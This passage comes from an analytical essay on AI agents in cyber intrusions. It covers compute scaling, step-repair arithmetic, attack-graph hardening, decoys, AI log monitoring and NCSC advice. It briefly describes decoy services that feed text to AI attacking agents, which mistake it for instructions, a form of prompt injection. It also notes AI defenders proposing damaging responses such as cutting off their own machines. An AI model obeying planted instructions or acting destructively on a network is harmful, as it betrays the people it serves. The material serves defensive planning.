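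They also turned the idea into a forecasting method, which estimates the success rate on each task from a moderate number of attempts, fits a distribution to those rates, and calculates the rest of the curve. On artificial data, this recovered the exponent *b* about as accurately as the usual curve-fitting method did with 100 to 10,000 times as much compute. But fitting the distribution requires an assumption about tasks the model has never solved. The model may have a one-in-a-million chance of solving some of them and no chance of solving others, and a forecast for very large budgets depends almost entirely on the proportion of each.

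### Restarting and repairing

An intrusion is a chain of steps. Suppose it has 32, like The Last Ones, and the agent has an 80% chance of completing each one. If a single failure ends the run, the agent completes all 32 steps in about one run in 1,260 (0.8^32). If it can try each step up to three times, it fails a step only when all three tries fail, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). Its chance of completing all 32 steps is then 77% (0.992^32).

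The difference in the number of moves is just as large. An agent that starts again after every failure makes about five moves per run on average, and about 6,300 for each completed intrusion. An agent that retries the failed step makes about 45 moves for each completed intrusion.

All of this depends on the agent noticing that a step has failed. If it carries on in ignorance, the run is lost.

| Share of failures the agent notices | Runs that complete all 32 steps |
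|---|---|
| None | 0.08% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 100% | 77% |

Going from 90% to 100% doubles the completion rate without making the agent better at the steps. The agent must also be able to undo any damage from the failed try, and the next try must have a real chance of working.

Detection makes repair even more valuable. If each move carries a 0.1% risk that a defender ends the intrusion for good, the agent that keeps restarting has only a 13% chance of ever finishing, because it makes so many moves. The agent that repairs finishes 74% of the time in a single run.

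An experiment in programming offers some support for this. *Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) compared strategies at equal token budgets, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. Taking many independent samples levelled off at 86.7% of tasks solved, even with a perfect checker to pick out any correct one. Running the code, reading which test had failed and revising the code reached 100%, a difference of two tasks. The failed tests also gave the model the offending input and the expected answer, which is far more help than a network gives an intruder. More generally, the type of feedback mattered. Reports from a linter, which inspects code without running it, did not help with faults that appear only when the code runs.

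Noticing and undoing errors therefore matters more than restarting, at least while the agent is on a workable route. Restarting helps when the mistake was made earlier. *When Agents Slow Down* attributes diminishing returns in long sessions to the agent committing early to one approach and then finding it increasingly hard to abandon. On a shape-packing puzzle, the researchers estimated that a session stopped beating fresh attempts at 38 million tokens. They correctly predicted that a budget of 100 million tokens would go furthest in three parallel sessions. Their ratings imply that three sessions would find a better solution than one long session about 82% of the time, and than ten short sessions about 89% of the time. On a real network, though, the second session may meet a defender whom the first has alerted.

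### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an even simpler model of long tasks, based on tests by the research organisation METR. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially with task length, and its half-life is the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. The agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, which are about a quarter as long.

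The 32-step chain works the same way, with steps in place of minutes. At 80% success per step, the half-life is about 3 steps, and three tries per step raise it to about 86. Ord took the model's rough fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* revised the constant-rate model after a more flexible curve fitted the data better. Under the constant-rate model, doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success. The revised model instead raises that chance to the power of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then manage 35% of two-hour tasks instead of 25%, and 20% of four-hour tasks instead of 6%. For humans, the fitted value was about 0.37 instead of 0.6, so their success rate falls even more slowly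 as tasks get longer.

The slowing decline in success rates on longer tasks could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets, but a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, as Ord noted in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 4 hours and the other half have one of 30 minutes. The average success rate is then 55% on one-hour tasks, 38% on two-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. The decline slows even though the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

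Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curve of success against task length cannot rule out a constant or rising risk of failure within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate variation between tasks from chance. Zhao found no sign of a falling risk in METR's data. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the runs suggested a rising risk, but only under assumptions that the data can't test. The result for the newer release depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. A rising risk could mean that errors build up during a task, or that longer tasks are harder for an agent than their human completion times suggest.

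The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts for operations that are long or must be reliable. Ord points out that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. I would not assume that an agent's risk of failure falls once it is halfway through an intrusion.

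### What logarithmic returns cost

If each doubling of tokens adds five percentage points, close to the rate in AISI's example, going from 30% to 60% takes six doublings, or 64 times the tokens. An attacker who started with 10 million tokens would need 640 million. Reaching 90% would take another six doublings, or about 41 billion tokens in total.

By the same arithmetic, if token prices halve, the same money buys twice as many tokens and adds five points. A tenfold price cut adds about 17 points.

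A five-point gain from doubling the tokens is worth more at the bottom of the range than in the middle. Going from 5% to 10% doubles the successes, so the number of tokens per success stays the same if every run uses its full budget. Going from 30% to 35% raises the number of tokens per success by about 70%. An attacker at 30% might do better to use the extra tokens on a second attempt, which would bring the chance of at least one success to 51% if the attempts were independent. By this calculation, extending a single attempt is better only while its chance of success is below about 5%.

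However, a logarithmic curve is poor evidence that an agent is searching. Brown and colleagues' repeated attempts also gained about five points per doubling, because the tasks varied in difficulty. Variation in task length can produce the same kind of curve without any luck or searching, because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI estimates that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. Suppose the tasks in a test are spread evenly over ten doublings of length, from 1 minute to 17 hours, and the tokens needed rise in proportion to length. Each doubling of the token budget brings another tenth of the tasks within reach, even if the agent makes no wrong moves.

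### What the two hypotheses predict

Since one model's curve can't separate the two hypotheses, the predictions below compare models, or different ways of using the same budget.

| | If search drives the gains | If reasoning drives the gains | Which prediction the evidence bears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel runs | Each run adds to the chance of success | Little gain once every run lacks the same idea | Neither clearly |
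| Weak models catching up | A fixed multiple of the tokens closes the gap | The multiple grows with difficulty, or none is enough | Search on short tasks, reasoning on long ones |
| Cheaper tokens | All models get further | Only models that can still make progress get further | Reasoning on long tasks |
| New model releases | Modest gains at a fixed budget | Sudden jumps at a fixed budget | Reasoning, with a caveat |
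| Plateaus | All models stop where the known moves run out | Weaker models stop earlier | Reasoning, for the models that have stopped |

McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel runs help least in persistent environments, but that may only mean that long tasks need long runs. METR's data provide better evidence. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. So failures tend to repeat, and a forecaster who puts an average success rate into the formula will expect too much from parallel runs. But a missing tool can cause repeated failure as easily as a missing idea can. Mythos Preview finished only some of its runs on The Last Ones, so more runs would still help that model.

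Weaker models can nearly catch up on short tasks when given more inference compute. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran models on Cybench, a set of 39 security puzzles. The cheap open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per puzzle and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10, close to GPT-5.5's 94.1%. Each additional success cost about $4.60, compared with an average of $1.03 per success at the lower limit. DeepSeek also made about 145 tool calls per puzzle, compared with GPT-5.5's 21. The extra calls matter little in a puzzle, but on a monitored network many of them would give a defender another chance to notice the intrusion.

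Brown and colleagues found that, within a model family, a weaker model needed a roughly fixed multiple of the attempts to match a stronger one, as the search hypothesis predicts. The models' curves had similar shapes when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, but those of weaker models lay further to the right. One exception was the Pythia family, whose eight models solved none of a set of programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts at each. AISI's security tests seem to fit a fixed multiple less well, since newer models gain more from large budgets and GLM-5.2 stalled partway through The Last Ones.

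That stall and the even weaker performance of DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $1.19 per run, are also the best evidence on how much cheaper tokens help. Neither model got through the network, despite the low prices. Low prices matter much more for a model that can already finish it some of the time.

Performance does jump at new releases. AISI found a jump between two versions of Mythos Preview, and on Zero Energy the Astra models succeeded in every completed run where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. But a long chain exaggerates small gains in reliability, as with the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. A forecaster who sees only the completion rate might credit the newer model with new ideas when it has only become more careful. Being more careful is a form of better judgement, so the jumps still give the reasoning hypothesis some support, but they don't support its claim about inventing moves.

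### What a forecaster should track

*CT0* (2026), a paper on a security model, argues that a Cybench score without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model". Suppose two models both succeed 30% of the time with 2 million tokens, but each doubling of tokens adds one percentage point for the first and five for the second. With 128 million tokens, they reach 36% and 60%, a difference that can't be predicted from their scores at 2 million. A forecaster would therefore learn most from the whole curve of success rate against tokens, especially whether it was still rising when the test stopped. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks.

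Even the curve can mislead if a model fails for reasons other than ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench in Kassianik and colleagues' test, behind much weaker models, because it refused in 106 runs. It solved the puzzle in each of the other 11. A curve for one kind of work also doesn't carry over to another. When the same researchers had DeepSeek v4 Flash investigate recorded attacks for a defender, doubling its spending limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

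Results for each task over repeated runs are more useful than an average because they separate tasks a model sometimes solves from tasks it never solves. More compute will let the model succeed at many of the tasks it sometimes solves. For those it never solves, a useful test is whether a new model can solve them with the same amount of compute.

It would also help to know how many times more tokens an old model needs than a new one to get the same result, and whether that multiple grows with task length. If it stays constant, falling prices will fairly predictably let cheap models match today's best results. If it grows, price is a poor guide to who can carry out a long intrusion.

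Evaluators rarely publish how often an agent notices a failed step and gets past it, which is the number that matters most in the 32-step example. They could calculate it from their existing run records. In tests with defenders, they could also count how many alerts each recovery sets off, since an attacker that sets off many alerts will run out of chances to recover before it uses up its tokens.

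## How should networks be designed if attackers can search cheaply?

The owner of a network can use an attack graph to decide what to fix. If the graph shows every route to a valuable machine, the owner can look for the cheapest set of changes that blocks them all. Those changes stop an attacker who only combines moves in the graph, but a good design also has to limit the damage from moves that nobody foresaw.

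### Cutting every listed route

Suppose an attacker outside a network wants to reach a database, D. The network also has a web server, W, a mail server, M, and an application server, P. The attack graph contains six moves.

| Move | Route | Cost of removing it | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Outside to W | 8 | 80% |
| b | Outside to M | 6 | 80% |
| c | W to P | 3 | 50% |
| d | M to P | 3 | 50% |
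| e | M to D | 4 | 50% |
| f | P to D | 6 | 80% |

The attacker has three routes: a-c-f, b-d-f and b-e. Removing moves b and c breaks every route at a cost of 9. The more obvious defence, removing the two moves that end at the database (e and f), also breaks every route but costs 10.

No cheaper set of these removals exists. If each move is a pipe whose capacity is its removal cost, three units of water can flow along a-c-f, two along b-d-f and four along b-e, all at once, without exceeding any capacity. Stopping all nine units therefore costs at least 9. Standard algorithms solve this "minimum cut" problem quickly even on large graphs.

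The problem becomes harder when one change can remove several moves. Suppose c and e rely on the same flaw, and one patch costing 5 removes both. Applying the patch and removing d costs 8 in total, less than the previous best. Choosing the cheapest set of such changes is a version of set cover, the NP-hard problem from the earlier password example.

In *Minimum-Cost Network Hardening Using Attack Graphs* (2006), Wang, Noel and Jajodia work backwards from the target to write a logical formula for what the attacker needs, using only conditions that an administrator can change directly. In the small network, the attacker succeeds if a, c and f are all available, or b, d and f, or b and e. The defender has to make all three parts of that formula false by blocking one move in each, and there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 ways to choose those moves. Many of these overlap, and the method keeps the one with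 the lowest cost. With 30 routes of five moves each, there would be 5^30 ways, or about 10^21.

A common approximation repeatedly picks the change that breaks the most remaining routes for its cost. Here it would start with the patch, which breaks two routes at a cost of 2.5 each, and then remove d. That happens to be the best answer, but with 1,000 routes the result could cost about 7.5 times the optimum in the worst case. The defender doesn't have to list every route first. A program can find one open route, choose changes that break all the routes found so far, and repeat until it finds no more.

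### Planning against an attacker who replies

Few owners can afford to close every route, so they also need to know what a partial repair achieves. Speicher and colleagues model a defender who repairs the network first and an attacker who then chooses the best attack on what remains. The first use of a repair can cost more than later ones, since a patch is expensive to develop but cheap to install again. The program returns a set of repair plans, leaving out any plan if a different one would reduce either the cost or the attacker's chance of success without increasing the other.

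The program judges each plan by the attacker's best single route and assumes that the attack fails if any move on that route fails. Speicher and colleagues chose this shortcut to save computation, because finding the best strategy for an attacker who adapts had proved feasible only for networks of up to 25 machines. On the small network, the shortcut makes a large difference. The last column below assumes that the attacker can try each move once, that the outcomes are independent, and that failed moves do the attacker no harm.

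| Defender's spending | Changes | Success on the best single route | Success if the attacker can switch routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 40% | 69% |
| 4 | Remove e | 32% | 51% |
| 5 | Patch c and e | 32% | 32% |
| 8 | Patch c and e, remove d | 0% | 0% |

The patch costs one unit more than removing e, but against an attacker who can switch routes, it cuts the chance of success from 51% to 32%. The program would still drop the patch, because it considers only the attacker's best single route, and by that measure both options give 32%. AI agents do back out of failed paths and try others, so plans made this way may leave too many second-best routes open.

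Speicher and colleagues tested the program on artificial networks with an average of five vulnerabilities and five possible repairs per machine. The problem is PSPACE-hard, but the program solved more than half of the cases with up to 800 machines within 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. When the defender had 2.5 times the smallest budget that made any difference, it could close every listed route in almost half of the solved cases.

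Increasing the attacker's budget barely changed how many cases the program could solve. The researchers suggest that a budget above about five times the minimum gave the attacker no better routes to consider. If so, an attacker limited to listed moves soon runs out of useful ways to spend more.

### How many unknown flaws would an attacker need?

A patch can remove only a flaw that somebody has found. In *k-Zero Day Safety* (2010), Wang, Jajodia, Singhal and Noel therefore rated a network by *k*, the smallest number of different unknown flaws an attacker would need to reach a given target. They assumed that the attacker can use every known weakness freely and that any reachable service might contain an unknown flaw. Flaws in copies of the same product count only once, since one discovery works against all of them. A target behind three barriers therefore has a *k* of 3 if the barriers come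 from three different makers, but 1 if they are all the same product.

Calculating *k* exactly is NP-hard in general, but checking whether a network reaches a small value of *k* is feasible. The rating deliberately leaves out how likely each flaw is, which nobody could estimate well, so *k* stays the same when AI makes flaws easier to find, even though the network becomes less safe.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of holding an unknown flaw in any given product. If a target has a single route with a *k* of 3, the chance that the attacker holds all three flaws needed is one in a million. If AI raises the 1% to 30%, that chance rises to 2.7%, 27,000 times higher. With 20 such routes that share no products, the attacker has a 42% chance of holding all the flaws needed for at least one route. To get a single route back to one in a million, the owner would need 12 different products in a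 row, and few organisations could run a network like that.

The change is even greater if an attacker can reliably find a flaw by spending enough on computation. Each extra barrier then adds only the price of one more flaw. At $10,000 per flaw, the attacker pays $30,000 when *k* is 3 and $50,000 when *k* is 5. Using different products in successive layers therefore only adds to the attacker's difficulty, whereas it multiplies that difficulty when finding flaws depends on luck.

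Software makers can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, says that Claude Mythos Preview has already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Each fix further lowers an attacker's chance of success if owners install it.

Mistakes in configuration are a different problem, because *k* counts flaws in products. If one setting differs from the owner's description, an attacker may be able to break into a network with a *k* of 3 on paper without using any unknown flaws. AISI's setup error on Zero Energy was this kind of mistake.

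### Measures that don't depend on the list

Defensive measures differ in how much they rely on knowing the attacker's moves in advance.

| Measure | Effect on listed moves | Effect on an unlisted move |
|---|---|---|
| Removing known weaknesses | Can close every route | Usually none |
| Dividing the network into segments | Fewer machines within reach | The same, unless the move defeats the barrier |
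| Narrow privileges | Each captured account is worth less | The same, unless the move grants greater rights |
| Short-lived credentials | A stolen password or token soon stops working | The same, unless the attacker can renew it |
| Monitoring and decoys | Each try risks discovery | The same, if the move leaves traces |

The defense in the first row is meant for the case where intrusion is mainly a search problem. The others still work, at least partly, if agents invent new moves, because they limit what a successful move achieves or make each attempt riskier for the attacker.

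In an undivided network of 100 machines, an attacker who captures one can try a new exploit on the other 99. If the owner splits the network into ten segments of ten machines, connected only through guarded gateways, the attacker can try the exploit directly on only nine other machines and the gateway. This protection doesn't require the owner to know what the exploit is. But all traffic between segments now depends on the gateways, and a flaw in one of them would undo much of the benefit.

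Credentials have to expire very quickly to stop an AI agent. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents acted about once every 11 seconds. At that speed, an agent can take about 330 actions before a one-hour token expires, and about 55 before a ten-minute token does. Expiry was a stronger defence against human intruders, who might need a day to decide what to do with a stolen password.

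Decoys are fake machines, accounts or files that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, so any contact with one is a strong sign of an intruder. If an attacker chooses each target blindly from 20 real machines and 5 decoys, the chance of making five hops without touching a decoy is 33%. With 20 decoys, it falls to 3%. In the earlier *s*/(*s* + *h*) model, decoys raise *h*, the risk of discovery on each try, but mostly for attackers who explore blindly, since an attacker who can recognise a decoy avoids it.

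*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses a controlled experiment with human attackers. More than 130 professional testers attacked a network, with or without decoys, and the experimenters told only some of them that deception might be in use. Decoys combined with a warning affected the attackers most. A defender may therefore gain by announcing that a network contains decoys, as long as the announcement doesn't reveal where they are.

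An AI attacker may mistake text from its target for instructions, a weakness that human attackers lack. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built decoy services that exploit this weakness, and the decoys worked against agents more than 95% of the time. That result is two years old, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

### What AI monitoring costs

Monitoring raises *h* only if a person or program reads the logs in time. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) calculated in *BlueSTAR* what it would take for a language model to read all of them. Their main test network had only ten company machines and six industrial controllers, but it produced 234,000 tokens of logs per second.

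| | All the raw logs | Only extracted warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost with Claude Opus 4.7 | $37 million | $2,000 |
| Yearly cost with GPT-4o-mini | $1.1 million | $60 |
| Correct actions by GPT-4o-mini in one attack | 18 of 469 | 4 of 4 |

A rate of 234,000 tokens per second is about 7.4 trillion tokens a year, so the larger figure of $37 million works out to $5 per million tokens. The cheaper method uses ordinary programs to pick out suspicious events, group them by the account responsible and identify what a response should act on. The language model receives only the resulting short report.

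Opus 4.7 was also 3.7 times too slow to keep up with the raw logs. Four copies, each reading a quarter of the logs, might keep up, though they would need a way to combine their findings. Boboila and colleagues consider speed a fundamental barrier that better models can't remove, but cost and accuracy look like the more serious obstacles.

The accuracy figures come from a trial in which GPT-4o-mini proposed actions without carrying them out. Of its 469 proposals, 313 would have cut off the defender's own machine, and five would have deleted the account of the server that issues the network's digital certificates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, did no better with raw logs. All 20 of its sampled responses wrongly proposed cutting off a machine.

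BlueSTAR uses fixed rules for clear-cut threats and a language model for ambiguous ones. The researchers ran seven attack scenarios on two networks. The rules alone contained the attack in the three scenarios where the signs were clear. In two others, the attacker copied all five protected files when the network had only the rules, but none when it had the full BlueSTAR system.

The language model's main advantage was that it could detect when a response had failed. In a separate comparison, an attacker with a stolen administrator's password kept logging back in, and the rules ended the session each time. A language model with a record of earlier responses detected that the attacker had returned, cut off the machine and recommended changing the password.

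These attackers followed scripts with a fixed order of fallback moves and didn't adapt to the defence, so the experiments can't show how BlueSTAR would do against an agent like GPT-6 Astra. The defence also checks for threats in cycles of about a minute, and can't detect whether a response worked until a later cycle. Boboila and colleagues cite an average of 29 minutes for real attackers to move from their first machine to a second. A cycle is much shorter than that average, but the fastest case on record took 27 seconds.

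### Searching your own network first

A network's owner can look up the software on every machine and the rules of every firewall, which an intruder has to discover at some risk. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore Armed Forces used this advantage to plan attacks for a training exercise on a network of 46 machines. Experts had needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack routes for such an exercise.

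The researchers first had two existing AI agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, start as outsiders. In three runs each, lasting 2 to 5.5 hours, neither agent moved from one machine to another. The agents kept track of what they had found but made poor tactical decisions. One rejected a potentially useful exploit because of a version number, without trying the exploit. The other kept losing its connection and repeated the same exploit to get it back, instead of making the connection more stable.

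AEGIS starts with full access. It lists the software on every machine, looks for published exploits and tries each one separately, using its access to the machine to check whether the exploit worked. It then builds an attack graph from the successful exploits, recording the access that each one needs and provides. A search program combines these exploits into complete routes and runs the routes on the network. Testing replaces much of the expert labour that made action models expensive for earlier planners.

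Tung and colleagues report that this reduced the preparation from months to days, and that participants in the exercise rated the resulting routes about as highly as those written by experts. AEGIS ran on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, so its advantage probably didn't come from a stronger model. But its design differed from that of the two outside agents, and the researchers didn't test it without its full access, so it's unclear from the comparison how much of the improvement came from knowing the network.

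AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week defensive exercise in which several models looked for mistakes in a separate copy of the institute's own cloud research platform. The copy held no real data. One model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data. Finding this route cost less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI's engineers found the route understandable but unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

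This is only partial evidence that full knowledge is an advantage. The models found the route by probing the live copy with an ordinary researcher's access, both on their own and with a human directing them. An intruder with a researcher's stolen account could have done the same. Reading the source code, which an outsider usually can't do, produced the most reports of serious problems but also the most false or exaggerated ones.

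The owner's real advantage was that it could fail safely. One basic commercial alarm system raised no alert about the autonomous agents, but a more advanced one detected their repeated attempts to use other credentials. Those attempts might have ended an intrusion on the real platform, but in the exercise they had no consequences for the models, and the security team learned which of its alarms worked.

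This changes Breunig's spending contest between attackers and defenders. A network's owner needs to block only one step of a five-step route, and can search without having to avoid detection. But the owner has to find every route that an attacker might find, and tokens are only a small part of the cost of doing that.

### Repair is slower than search

At AISI, source-code analysis was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time. Experienced engineers had to separate the real dangers in its reports from deliberate design choices and from problems that another part of the system already prevented. Cheaper tokens would produce more reports without giving those engineers more time to review them.

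The average number of unrepaired flaws equals the rate at which new ones become known multiplied by the average time to fix them. An organisation that receives 20 serious updates a month and takes a month to install each has about 20 open flaws. If AI raises the number of updates to 200 a month, the organisation has to install each within three days to stay at 20. The Record, a security news site, reports that the NCSC expects an "unprecedented volume of updates" as AI exposes old flaws more quickly.

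Some systems will never receive an update. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* quotes the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse as saying that organisations must replace technology that its makers no longer support, or bring it back within support. Defenders also can't safely automate every repair. Boboila and colleagues give the example of a network's main administrator account. Its password may be stored in scheduled tasks and service settings that nobody has listed, so changing it automatically could disrupt those services in the middle of an attack. Software can therefore only block the account and call for a human.

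AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, suggests using AI for hardening, detection and response. In September, Dave Chismon of the NCSC was more cautious about letting AI act alone, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Defenders often can't tell whether a precaution worked, whereas attackers know whether an exploit did. A defender's mistake also affects a working system; a patch might break the staff's remote access, for example. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action, and suggests judging any automation partly by how predictable and reversible it is.

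Like the intruders Heelan describes, defenders can't risk a wrong move on a live network, but because they own the network, they can make a much better copy to rehearse on than an intruder can.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

Peter Haigh wrote the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* in December 2026, prompted by AISI's Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Haigh warns that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. He considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's security standards. But he adds that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

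According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC has three priorities. First, organisations should disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet. They should put many of the remaining systems behind a login service or a private network, monitor them continuously and patch them "within hours (rather than days)". Second, they should replace or take offline any exposed old system that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that an intruder may already be in it. Third, they should strengthen the rest of the network with better logins, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents.

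Fast patching mainly protects against attackers who use known flaws. Disconnecting a system also protects against previously unknown flaws, because an outside attacker can't exploit a system they can't reach. *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, from New Zealand's NCSC, likewise calls reducing exposure one of the most effective measures, while telling organisations to assume that an attacker will get in anyway.

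Zero Energy provides little evidence for putting the internet-facing edge first. Because of the setup error, the models effectively began inside the network, so the test is more relevant to the wider estate, the NCSC's last priority. The argument for starting at the edge is based on older reasoning about exposure, and the NCSC says its advice isn't new.

The NCSC expects attacks by current models to be detectable, which helps only if someone responds in time. AISI's test can't confirm that the attacks would be detected, because nobody was monitoring the network. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, since AISI estimates that they trail the best models by four to six months. Organisations that need several years to replace old equipment would still be using much of it by then.
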